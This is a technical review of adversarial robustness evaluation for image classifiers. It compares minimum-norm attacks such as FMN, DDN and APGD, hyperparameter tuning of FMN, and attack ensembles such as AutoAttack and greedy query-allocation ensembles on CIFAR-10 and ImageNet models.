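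The difference of logits ratio divides the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 6.1 and the next two largest are 4.8 and 3.5, the ratio is 1.3/2.6 = 0.5. Unlike cross-entropy, the ratio does not depend on the scale of the logits. Adam is an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each pixel value. APGD adds three quarters of the new gradient step to a quarter of the previous move.

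Some of the reassembled attacks differ from the published ones. Sheatsley and colleagues removed the averaging with the original image from FAB's update rule and kept only the move back towards the original after a success. They argue that the averaging makes no sense for attacks that don't estimate a boundary, and they read Croce and Hein's experiments as showing that the move back affected performance far more. The reassembled FAB is still a different algorithm, so its results may not apply to the published one. Sheatsley and colleagues did not take apart DDN or FMN.

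Sheatsley and colleagues ran each attack in untargeted form only, for 1,000 iterations in ten trials. Three of their seven datasets contain images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The other four contain measurements of phishing websites, malware and network traffic.

To account for differences in computation, AttackBench limits queries, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues add the running time T to the distance:

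B = ‖δ‖ₚ + θT

The total is the distance plus θ times the time, with θ ranging from 0, which ignores time, to 2. Suppose one attack has a distance of 0.30 and a time of 0.10, and another has a distance of 0.35 and a time of 0.02. At θ = 0, the first has the lower total, 0.30 against 0.35. At θ = 2, the totals are 0.50 and 0.39, so the second has the lower total. The time term makes sense for an attacker with limited time, but only θ = 0 is relevant to an evaluator who wants the smallest distance.

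One benchmark compares 576 attacks with the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which at each budget takes the result of whichever attack leaves the model least accurate. It ranks the attacks by the area between each one's accuracy curve and the ensemble's. None of the 576 was the best at every budget.

The Pareto Ensemble Attack chooses one attack for all the images at a given budget, so it is weaker than the per-sample minimum. In the earlier example, two attacks each fool a different one of two images at a budget of 0.4. The Pareto Ensemble Attack gives an accuracy of 50% there, while the per-sample minimum gives 0%. An attack that matched the Pareto Ensemble Attack at every budget could therefore miss the smallest distance on many images.

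### How rankings change with the setting

Sheatsley and colleagues first compared attacks on MNIST in a conventional way, by the budget each needed to bring accuracy below 1%. In ℓ2, the best new combination needed half the budget of Carlini–Wagner, which ranked 69th. In ℓ∞, the best combination needed only 8% less budget than the best known attack.

The reassembled DeepFool and FAB never lowered accuracy below 1% in ℓ2, so this test assigned them an infinite budget and ranked them last. Yet both had lowered accuracy steeply while hardly changing the images. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that a single accuracy target is a crude measure and use the area between curves for the rest of the study.

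Sheatsley and colleagues then compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, close to 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. When they ignored time, rankings for different norms had little in common, especially those for ℓ0 and ℓ∞. How well a ranking carried over to another dataset depended on the norm. In ℓ0, rankings were similar on most datasets. In ℓ∞, the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rankings were almost the same, and the rankings for the two network datasets also agreed closely. The CIFAR-10 ranking did not match that of any other dataset in any norm. They attribute this to the larger number of values in each image, 3,072 compared with 784 for MNIST, but did not test this explanation separately.

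Adversarial training could change the ranking of attacks almost completely. In ℓ2 on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the normally trained model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An evaluator who chose attacks by testing them on an undefended model could therefore choose ones that work poorly on the defended model.

However, ranks can exaggerate such changes. Sheatsley and colleagues note that the ℓ2 attacks performed similarly on the normally trained MNIST model, so a small change in distance could move an attack many places in the ranking. Their pool also includes many combinations that nobody would use in practice. Among the published attacks in AttackBench, the ℓ2 results are more mixed. ALMA falls from 98.9% on the undefended C1 to 62.5% on C3, but DDN scores about 98% on both.

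Sheatsley and colleagues also compared pairs of attacks that differed in only one part. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy loss did better than the difference of logits ratio in 96% of pairs, 45 percentage points more than on normally trained models. They suggest that an attack benefits from using the same loss as the adversarial training.

Other parts had a more consistent effect. On normally trained models, Carlini and Wagner's change of variable was a disadvantage in all 86 comparisons where it made a statistically significant difference, though it was slightly better than clipping in their own MNIST test. Adam was the preferred update rule in half of the 503 significant comparisons that involved it, but Cinà and colleagues found that AttackBench's best attacks only occasionally used it. Both can be true because replacing plain gradient steps with Adam may improve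 one attack, while another attack that uses plain steps and a good step schedule does better still.

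## Experiments that vary an attack's settings

Every attack has settings that its user must choose, such as the size of its steps. The two rounds of tuning by Pintor and colleagues, per image and then once for all images, show how much these choices matter. These are the median ℓ2 distances for five attacks on the CIFAR-10 model by Madry and colleagues:

| Attack | Settings chosen per image | One choice for all images | Increase |
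|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 10% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.63 | 0.86 | 37% |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3% |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 17% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 28% |

Brendel–Bethge drops from second place to joint last, although the algorithm and the images are the same. Part of its increase may come from the choice of starting points, because the per-image test also kept the best of three random starts. The differences can be much larger in other norms. On the Madry MNIST model in ℓ1, FAB's median rose from 3.08 to 225.7, while FMN's rose from 2.95 to 4.18.

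### How individual settings act

The result of the Carlini–Wagner attack depends on the first value of c, the number of values it tries and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Suppose an image needs c = 32, and the attack multiplies c by ten after each failure until it succeeds. If it starts at 0.001, it succeeds on the sixth try, at c = 100. With nine tries in total, it has three left to bring c back down, but it would have six left if it started at 1.

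The learning rate also affects the search for c. If the steps are too small for the image to reach the boundary in the available iterations, the attack raises c even if it was already large enough. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried four starting values of c with four learning rates, both ranging from 0.001 to 1.

DDN avoids this search, which Rony and colleagues say takes a lot of computation, but its starting length can matter in short runs. The published algorithm starts at 1, while SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_ddn* documents a default of 8/255, or about 0.03. With γ fixed at 0.05, an attack that starts at 8/255 needs 94 failed steps in a row to reach a length of 3. Those steps make little difference in a run of 1,000, but they take up almost half of a run of 200.

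The right step size also depends on the norm. FMN's gradient steps have a fixed ℓ2 length, and a step of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞, and 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms.

After each success, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original image. A smaller move would shorten the perturbation more slowly, while a larger one would take the attack further from the boundary, where its linear estimate is less accurate.

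### An option that matters mostly at small distances

AttackBench's ℓ2 results include two versions of DDN from the AdvLib library, the default and one labelled DDN-NQ. Their optimality scores differ by 15.6 points on one model and not at all on another:

| Model | Range of distances in the plotted curves | DDN-NQ | Default DDN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | up to about 0.12 | 98.0% | 82.4% | 15.6 |
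| C1 | up to about 0.5 | 98.0% | 93.3% | 4.7 |
| C2 | up to about 2.5 | 88.7% | 87.2% | 1.5 |
| C5 | up to about 3 | 96.6% | 96.3% | 0.3 |
| C4 | up to about 10 | 83.2% | 83.2% | 0.0 |

NQ probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning that the attack does not round pixel values to the 256 levels of an image file. Cinà and colleagues do not define the label, but this reading would explain why the gap shrinks as the distances grow.

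One level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.05, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.0009, which is less than half a level, so rounding would restore the original image exactly. A rounded perturbation of length 0.05 can change at most 162 of the 3,072 values, by one level each. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of their larger entries would still change the image after rounding, but far fewer perturbations are possible than without rounding. At a length of 3, an evenly spread perturbation changes each value by about 14 levels, and typical rounding errors would lengthen it by only about 0.02%.

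Both versions succeeded on every image for C3, so the default must have lost points by returning larger perturbations. If the default does round, its larger perturbations may be necessary, because an evaluator who requires adversarial examples that can be saved as ordinary image files can't use the smaller unrounded perturbations. If any values between 0 and 1 are allowed, as in the formal problem, both kinds of result are valid and the unrounded version is better.

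### Automatic tuning of FMN

In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), a research group in Cagliari that includes Pintor, automated the choice of settings for FMN and called the method HO-FMN. They treated the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule as settings, along with numerical values such as the learning rate, but left FMN's rule for changing the size limit as it was. They worked in ℓ∞, where the original FMN had performed worst, and used nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models.

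The losses were cross-entropy and the difference of logits. The optimisers were gradient descent and Adam, each with a variant, and there were four schedules. A search method called CFO used 100 images to choose the numerical values. Floris and colleagues then compared the accuracy left at a budget of 8/255 with published results for AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes two versions of APGD.

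With the difference of logits, the average accuracy over the nine models was between 64% and 68%, depending on the optimiser and schedule. AutoAttack's average was 64%. With cross-entropy, the average was between 83% and 96%, and in several runs the attack didn't fool the model on any image. Testing with only cross-entropy would have greatly overestimated the robustness of all nine models.

The agreement with AutoAttack is only approximate. On individual models, the best configuration's accuracy ranged from seven points below AutoAttack's to five points above it. With 100 images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error from sampling alone is about five points. Floris and colleagues also ran two configurations on 1,000 other images and describe the results as comparable with AutoAttack's, but show them only as curves.

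Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, revised both the attack and the search. In ℓ∞, the new version moves every pixel value by the same amount, following only the sign of the gradient. It also drops FMN's initial estimate of the distance to the boundary, which in preliminary tests had saved queries early on but had not substantially changed the final result. The search covered these choices:

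| Part | Options | Values to tune |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | difference of logits, cross-entropy, difference of logits ratio | none |
| Optimiser | gradient descent | learning rate (8/255 to 10), momentum, dampening, weight decay |
| Optimiser | Adam or AdaMax | learning rate (8/255 to 10), two averaging rates, weight decay |
| Schedule, for gradient descent only | cosine curve | none |
| Schedule, for gradient descent only | reduction on a plateau | size of the reduction, number of steps to wait |

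Weight decay normally keeps a network's weights small during training, but here it pulls the perturbation back towards zero. The plateau schedule reduces the step size when the loss stops improving. The standard version uses the average loss of a whole batch, so Mura and colleagues wrote one that adjusts the step size for each image separately.

Mura and colleagues tuned 12 configurations, combining each of three losses with gradient descent under two schedules and with Adam and AdaMax without a schedule. They tuned each configuration on each model by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. The first eight of 32 trials used spread-out, almost random values, and the other 24 used values chosen with the fitted model. Each trial ran the attack for 200 steps on 128 images, and the aim was to find the values that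 gave the smallest median distance.

Mura and colleagues tuned on up to 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images, and tested on 1,000 different images from each dataset. Nine of the 12 models were again CIFAR-10 models. The top-ranked configuration lowered their robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with default FMN, and the average fell from 68.1% to 65.5%. It lowered the accuracy of the three ImageNet models at 4/255 by 1.9 to 2.6 points. The paper gives no median distance for default FMN, so the improvement in distance appears only in its curves.

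The configuration with the smallest median distance in tuning did not always leave the lowest accuracy in the test. On four of the nine CIFAR-10 models, the second- or third-best configuration from tuning left a lower accuracy. The median distances were between 0.043 and 0.053, well above the test's budget of 8/255 (0.031), so the tuning and the test measured different parts of the robustness curve. Some of the medians were also so close that their order could have been due to chance.

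### Settings that do not carry over

Mura and colleagues retune the settings for every model and do not report how one model's settings perform on another. The learning rates they found suggest that settings tuned on one model could work less well on another. Gradient descent with the cosine schedule and the difference of logits ratio was among the three best configurations on all nine CIFAR-10 models, but its tuned learning rate ranged from 0.031 to 0.299. On the three ImageNet models, the top-ranked configurations had learning rates of 0.083, 0.19 and 10.

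Some of these values lie at the edge of the search range. Five of the 27 leading configurations on CIFAR-10 have the lowest learning rate allowed, while the ImageNet configuration with a learning rate of 10 has the highest learning rate, momentum and dampening allowed. Better values may lie outside the range, so the tuned results may not be the best FMN can do.

The best loss also varied with the dataset and model. On CIFAR-10, 22 of the 27 leading configurations used the difference of logits ratio, but the plain difference of logits ranked first on two of the three ImageNet models. Mura and colleagues suggest that the ratio makes step sizes easier to tune because it depends less on the scale of the logits. This can't be the whole reason, since an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient already ignores the scale of the loss.

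Sheatsley and colleagues had found the opposite on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, where cross-entropy nearly always beat the ratio. Cross-entropy also did much better in the second version of HO-FMN than in the first, and it was among the three best configurations on two models. The two versions differ in their step rule, search method and range of learning rates, and no experiment tests these changes separately. A loss that fails with one set of choices may therefore still work with others.

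*TsallisPGD* (2026) describes a fixed-budget attack on models that label every pixel of an image. The attack's loss has a parameter q that determines which pixels it concentrates on, based on how confident the model is about them. The paper reports that the best fixed q varies between settings, so the attack changes q during each run. It compares six schedules for q on validation images and chooses the one with the best average rank, in which q rises from −2 to 1. The final test uses this schedule unchanged for every dataset, model and budget. This removes the need to tune q for each model, although the schedule may not be the best one for a given model.

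APGD also adjusts its step size during the run. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it starts with a step of twice the budget and may halve the step at fixed checkpoints. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

### Charging for the tuning

Keeping the best result per image from several settings is a per-sample minimum, and the settings form an attack pool. Its results are valid upper bounds, but they cost more than a single run. Queries spent on choosing the settings count as well, so the full cost is

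queries per test image = (tuning queries) / (number of test images) + (queries of all runs on that image).

By this rule, the per-image results of Pintor and colleagues took more computation than the 1,000 queries they are reported for, a figure that counts only forward passes. FMN's results come from 12 runs per image, with six combinations of settings and two starting points, so they took about 12,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. The other attacks had a similar number of runs, so the comparison is reasonably even, but it does not show what any of them achieves with 1,000 queries in total.

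The same applies to Brendel and colleagues' curves, each of which can draw on up to 480 runs (five runs at each of 96 settings).

For HO-FMN, 32 trials of 200 steps on 128 images take about 1.64 million queries if each step makes one forward and one backward pass. Spread over 1,000 test images, that adds about 1,640 queries per image, close to AttackBench's limit of 2,000. Tuning all 12 configurations adds about 19,700 per image. With 10,000 test images, both per-image figures would be a tenth as large. Tuning therefore makes more sense for a large evaluation of one model than for a small one.

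Mura and colleagues also compare running times, excluding the time spent on tuning. On a batch of 128 images, tuned FMN with the difference of logits ratio loss took 5.3 seconds and reached a median distance of 0.053. APGD with the same loss, searching over five budgets, took 20.1 seconds and reached 0.054. The 0.001 difference in distance means little, because five halvings of the starting interval leave a gap of about 0.004 between budgets.

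Tuning one configuration took about 263 seconds. FMN would need 18 batches, or about 2,300 images, to recover that time at a saving of 14.9 seconds per batch. If all 12 configurations took equally long to tune, it would need about 27,000 images, more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains. These are rough estimates, since the tuning times may come from a different model.

### Tuned attacks against untuned rivals

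HO-FMN's results also show how the amount of tuning can decide which attack wins. This table compares three versions of FMN with the better of two versions of APGD on each of the nine CIFAR-10 models:

| Version of FMN | Lower accuracy than APGD | Equal | Higher accuracy than APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Top-ranked tuned configuration | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Best of three tuned configurations | 7 | 0 | 2 |

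Mura and colleagues report that their attack beats APGD on all but two of these models, which is true only of the last version. That version gets three tuned attempts per model, while APGD gets two untuned ones. Some of its wins are also very small. On one model, the best of its three attempts reduced accuracy to 71.7% and APGD reduced it to 71.8%, a difference of one image. The top-ranked configuration beat APGD on all three ImageNet models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, while default FMN lost on all three.

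They left out the full AutoAttack because including it would have meant comparing one attack with four. That is a fair reason when comparing the strength of single attacks. But they did not test whether tuning FMN finds smaller perturbations than using the same number of queries on a varied pool of attacks, which one needs to know to evaluate a model.

Selecting an attack's best configuration on the test images leaves its adversarial examples valid, but can exaggerate how well the attack would do on new images. Comparisons between attacks should therefore choose settings on separate images and give every attack a similar tuning allowance. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) follows part of this procedure in its experiments on language models. It chose all settings on held-out data and tuned the step size separately for ordinary PGD and its own version, with the same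 four candidates for each. However, it chose the settings by the number of successful attacks per second, which suits an attacker with limited time better than an evaluator looking for the smallest perturbation.

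## Experiments in building an attack ensemble

An evaluator can use the same number of queries to run several different attacks instead of tuning one. In an attack ensemble, the developers choose the attacks and their running times in advance, so anyone can run it on a new model without making further choices. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the most widely used ensemble, which works at a fixed perturbation budget.

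### AutoAttack

| Member | How it searches | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | gradient steps towards any wrong class | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with the difference of logits ratio | gradient steps towards one chosen class | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| FAB | smallest change that reaches one chosen class | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | random changes, using only the model's output scores | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

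The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, that means all of them.

None of the attacks in the ensemble needs tuning. APGD adjusts its own step size by checking its progress after 22, 41 and 57 of its 100 iterations, and more often after that. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check increased the loss. It also halves the step if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check.

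The members run one after another, and each attacks only the images that the earlier ones failed on. The query counts that Scionis and colleagues report for AutoAttack fit this procedure. If a FAB iteration takes three passes, an image that all four members fail on uses about 200 + 1,800 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 9,700 queries. On a CIFAR-10 model with 77.1% robust accuracy in ℓ2, AutoAttack used 7,566 queries per image on average, close to 77.1% of 9,700. On a model with zero robust accuracy, it used 195 queries per image.

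With a fixed perturbation budget, later attacks can skip images on which an earlier attack has already succeeded, because a second success on the same image doesn't change the result. A pool of minimum-norm attacks can't save queries this way, since a later attack may still find a smaller change.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different attacks. An attack can fail almost completely on some models, though at least one attack in the ensemble always worked well in their tests. Two attacks can also leave a model equally accurate while succeeding on different images. The table shows ℓ∞ robust accuracy for five of their CIFAR-10 models, at a budget of 0.031 for the first and 8/255 for the others.

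| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| A replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
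| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

On the first model, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack did best because it needs no gradients. On the third model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89%, although two other attacks in the ensemble fooled the model on every image.

The second reason matters less in these results. On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, all four members together lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points more than the best member alone. The largest gain was 2.17 points, on the model with bilateral adversarial training. AutoAttack therefore mainly protects against choosing an attack that fails on a particular model. This protection was valuable, because on 48 of 49 models accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the defence's developers had reported, by more than ten points on 13 of them.

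### Automating the choice

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's members by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice with AutoAE. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations that fool the model on the most additional images per iteration. Because an attack never adds more successes to a large ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it, AutoAE's success rate is provably at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best rate that any ensemble from the same attacks could reach in the same number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the model and images on which AutoAE builds the ensemble. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences, including the model used to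 build the ℓ2 ensemble. Accuracy was never higher than under AutoAttack, and on 29 defences it was lower than any previously known result, though by less than 0.1 points on 22 of them.

Much larger ensembles also bring only small gains against strong defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) describes an ensemble built by adding one attack at a time. Measured robustness kept falling with each addition, but on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences it was less than one percentage point lower with 17 attacks than with one. The paper recommends using only two attacks.

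### A greedy rule for minimum-norm attacks

AutoAE optimises success at one perturbation budget, whereas Scionis and colleagues wanted ensembles that approximate the whole robustness curve. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and APGDmin, a new version of APGD. Not every attack works in every norm. Each attack has one untargeted run and nine targeted runs, and all except ALMA and DDN also have five random restarts.

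A run lasts 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. The full ℓ2 pool has 95 runs, counting APGDmin separately for its two losses (cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio). Computing the pool's frontier therefore takes up to 95,000 queries per image, and the aim is to come close to it with far fewer.

The experiments used 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each. The ensembles were built on 17 of the models, and the other 13 were held out for testing.

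Every run starts with an allocation of zero. At each step, the greedy rule considers raising the allocation of one run to a higher multiple of 100 queries, up to 1,000. It scores each possible increase by

(optimality score after − optimality score before) / (queries added),

where the optimality score, the share of the frontier's gain that the ensemble achieves, is an average over the 17 models. The rule makes the increase with the highest value and repeats until it has spent the budget or nothing improves the score. Suppose that 100 more queries for one run would raise the score from 96.0% to 96.3%, and that a new run of 400 queries would raise it to 97.0%. The first option gains 0.3 points per 100 queries and the second 0.25, so the rule takes the first. It then recalculates the value of the second, which may have dropped.

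A restart can receive queries only if the attack's ordinary run is in the ensemble, and a targeted run can't receive more queries than the run towards the next more likely class.

Scionis and colleagues ran every attack once at full length and recorded the best distance every ten queries, so they could score any allocation without attacking the models again. An allocation of 200 queries is therefore scored from the first fifth of a longer run. FMN shrinks its steps over the whole run, so it would still be taking fairly large steps at that point. A run planned for 200 queries might find smaller distances.

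The greedy rule never reallocates queries, so an early choice stays in the ensemble even if later ones make it useless. The ensembles are also nested. The one for 8,000 queries contains the one for 4,000, so an evaluator can extend a smaller evaluation instead of starting again.

### APGDmin

APGDmin replaces APGD's fixed limit on perturbation size with one that it adjusts separately for each image during a single run. It sets the first limit from a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, then lowers it after each success and raises it after each failure, much as FMN does.

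APGDmin takes the same gradient steps as APGD but scales their size in proportion to the limit. If the limit falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the step also becomes 10% shorter. When a check leads APGDmin to halve its step, it continues from the closest adversarial example it has found, whereas APGD continues from the point with the highest loss. For ℓ1, APGDmin keeps the steps of APGD's ℓ1 variant, which change only some of the pixel values at a time.

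### What the rule selected

The table gives the queries per image that each attack received, adding up its ordinary, restarted and targeted runs.

| Norm | Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 3,200 | 5,900 | 8,500 |
| ℓ0 | PDPGD | 600 | 1,900 | 3,200 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin | 2,900 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 800 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
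| ℓ1 | FMN | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| ℓ2 | APGDmin | 1,600 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| ℓ2 | ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin | 3,200 | 7,000 | 7,500 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | – | – | 3,500 |

The rule allocated most of the larger budgets to more runs of the same few attacks. At 12,000 queries in ℓ2, ordinary runs received 3,300 queries, restarts 4,000 and targeted runs 4,700. Targeted runs also received 5,200 queries in ℓ0, but only 100 in ℓ∞ and none in ℓ1. Restarts received 9,300 queries in ℓ1 and 8,700 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack instead gives its gradient-based members 18 targeted runs and no restarts.

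### Why DDN is missing

None of the ℓ2 ensembles contains DDN, although it tied for first in AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking on CIFAR-10 and led on ImageNet. The greedy rule scores an attack by what it adds to the ensemble per query, whereas AttackBench scores each attack alone. An example with two images and three attacks shows how the results can differ. The frontier reaches zero at 1.0 in a larger test set, but only these two images matter for the example.

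| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Queries | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 83% |
| Attack Y | 0.40 | 0.70 | 400 | 75% |
| Attack Z | 0.70 | 0.40 | 400 | 75% |

X is the best single attack, but Y gains more per query, so the rule can start with Y. Adding X next would gain 17 points with 1,000 queries, by reducing the smallest distance on image 2, while adding Z would gain 25 points with 400 queries. Once the ensemble includes both Y and Z, the smallest distance is 0.40 on each image, and adding X doesn't reduce it further.

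If all three attacks had needed 400 queries, the rule would have started with X and kept it. No attack is redundant at the first step, so DDN's absence means that another attack gained at least as much per query at that step. At later steps, the chosen attacks may have already found most of the small distances that DDN could find. AutoAE also had DDN in its pool and left it out of its ℓ2 ensemble, which consists of three fixed-budget attacks.

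The version of DDN may also have contributed. Scionis and colleagues used the AdvLib version with its default settings. In AttackBench, that version scored well below DDN-NQ on a model with small distances, but only slightly below it on models with large ones. Most of the 30 models had adversarial training and probably have fairly large distances, so the choice of version would explain only part of the result. DDN's absence doesn't show that it is a weak attack or that it would add nothing to the finished ensemble.

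### Results on held-out models

The next table gives the average optimality score on the 13 held-out models.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

These averages differ by less than 0.4 points from those on the 17 construction models, so the selected ensembles carry over well to similar models. They carry over better than tuned learning rates, which varied widely between models.

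Scionis and colleagues also compared robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets. On CIFAR-10, these are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞; on ImageNet, they are 40, 3.0 and 4/255. This table counts the held-out models on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Optimality score at least as high | Robust accuracy at least as low | Of these, strictly lower | Average difference in robust accuracy |
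|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 9 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 12 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 1 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest gain came on I3, an ImageNet model trained against ℓ∞ attacks. In ℓ2, AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 20.3% and the ensemble lowered it to 15.5%, a difference of 48 images in 1,000. The 4,000-query ensemble had already lowered accuracy to 16.8%. Two other ImageNet models, I9 and I10, lost about four points each, but no held-out CIFAR-10 model lost more than 1.5 points.

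In ℓ∞, four of the five favourable results are ties, and the fifth is a win by 0.2 points, or two images. The ensemble's largest loss to AutoAttack in this norm is on the ImageNet model I6, at 33.1% compared with 32.2%.

### How fair the comparison is

The frontier comes from Scionis and colleagues' pool of attacks, so a score of 99.6% shows only that the ensemble nearly matches that pool. The pool omits FAB, Carlini–Wagner and the Brendel–Bethge attack, any of which might find smaller distances on some images. It also contains only gradient-based attacks, so it is unreliable on models whose gradients are useless.

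But the choice of frontier hardly affects which ensemble scores highest on a given model. Each ensemble's score is the area it removes divided by a number that is the same for all of them, so the ensemble with the smallest area under its curve always scores highest. The frontier can change the order only by setting the budget at which the measurement ends.

The measurement of AutoAttack's area is a more serious problem. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Robustness curves often flatten as they approach zero, and a straight line between two points there lies above the curve, which overstates AutoAttack's area and lowers its score.

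To illustrate the size of the error, suppose the frontier falls as (1 − ε/ε0)² and AutoAttack matches it exactly. If an evaluator measures the curve where accuracy is 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%, then joins these points and the curve's two ends with straight lines, AutoAttack scores 99.1% instead of 100%. Most of the lost 0.9 points come from the segment between 10% and zero accuracy.

The ensembles' actual lead over AutoAttack averages 1.1 points in ℓ1, 2.4 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ∞. On nine of the 13 held-out models, AutoAttack scored above 99.4% in ℓ∞, so the error in that norm is probably smaller than in the example. Even so, this kind of error could account for the whole ℓ∞ lead and part of the ℓ1 lead.

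Robust accuracy at the usual budgets, which involves no interpolation, confirms the advantage in ℓ2 and, less clearly, in ℓ1, but not in ℓ∞. This test somewhat favours AutoAttack, which searches at exactly those budgets, while the greedy rule spreads its effort over the whole curve.

AutoAttack also used fewer queries in all these single-budget tests. On I3 in ℓ2, it averaged 2,204 queries per image, while the larger ensemble used more than five times as many and the 4,000-query ensemble almost twice as many. On the held-out models, AutoAttack's averages ranged from 192 to 7,006 queries. It uses the most queries on robust models, where many images reach Square Attack.

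AutoAttack needs fewer queries than the ensemble at a single budget but more for a whole curve, because it has to run again at every budget. If half the images survive on average, ten budgets take AutoAttack almost 50,000 queries per image. The ensemble takes 12,000 and finds a distance for every image, which gives the complete curve. An evaluator who needs only robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ has little reason to replace AutoAttack with these ensembles. For ℓ2 curves, the ensembles are the better choice on models like those tested, and AutoAttack does not cover ℓ0.

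### Stopping early

More queries may not change the conclusion about a model. Scionis and colleagues ranked the 30 defences separately for each dataset and norm, using a Defense Optimality Index. The index divides the area under a model's own curve by the area under a reference curve, which is drawn from the largest distance that the ensemble found for each image on any model. Six of the eight rankings were the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Rankings differed much more between norms. C6, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranked first of 20 in ℓ∞ and 16th in ℓ2.

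An evaluator can use the nested ensembles to reject a weak defence early. Suppose the evaluator has run all 12,000 queries against defence A but only 4,000 against a new defence B, on the same images and in the same norm. Further queries can only reduce the distances found for B, so B's curve can't rise. If it already lies below A's at every perturbation budget, the evaluator can skip the remaining 8,000 queries.

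Scionis and colleagues show this with C6 as A and C9 as B in ℓ∞. At a budget of 8/255, C9 was 36.0% accurate after 4,000 queries, while C6 was 66.7% accurate after 12,000. C9's curve was also lower at all other budgets.

The rule works in only one direction. If B's curve lies above A's after 4,000 queries, B may be more robust, or the ensemble may not yet have found its smallest distances. The evaluator has to continue in that case, and also when the curves cross or lie close together. The same reasoning applies to the areas under the curves, but B may still be more robust at some budgets even if its area is smaller. The Defense Optimality Index is unsuitable for early stopping because it can rise as the evaluation continues. C9's index in ℓ0 rose from 60.8% to 64.6% between 4,000 and 12,000 queries because the curve for the largest distances fell by a greater proportion than C9's.

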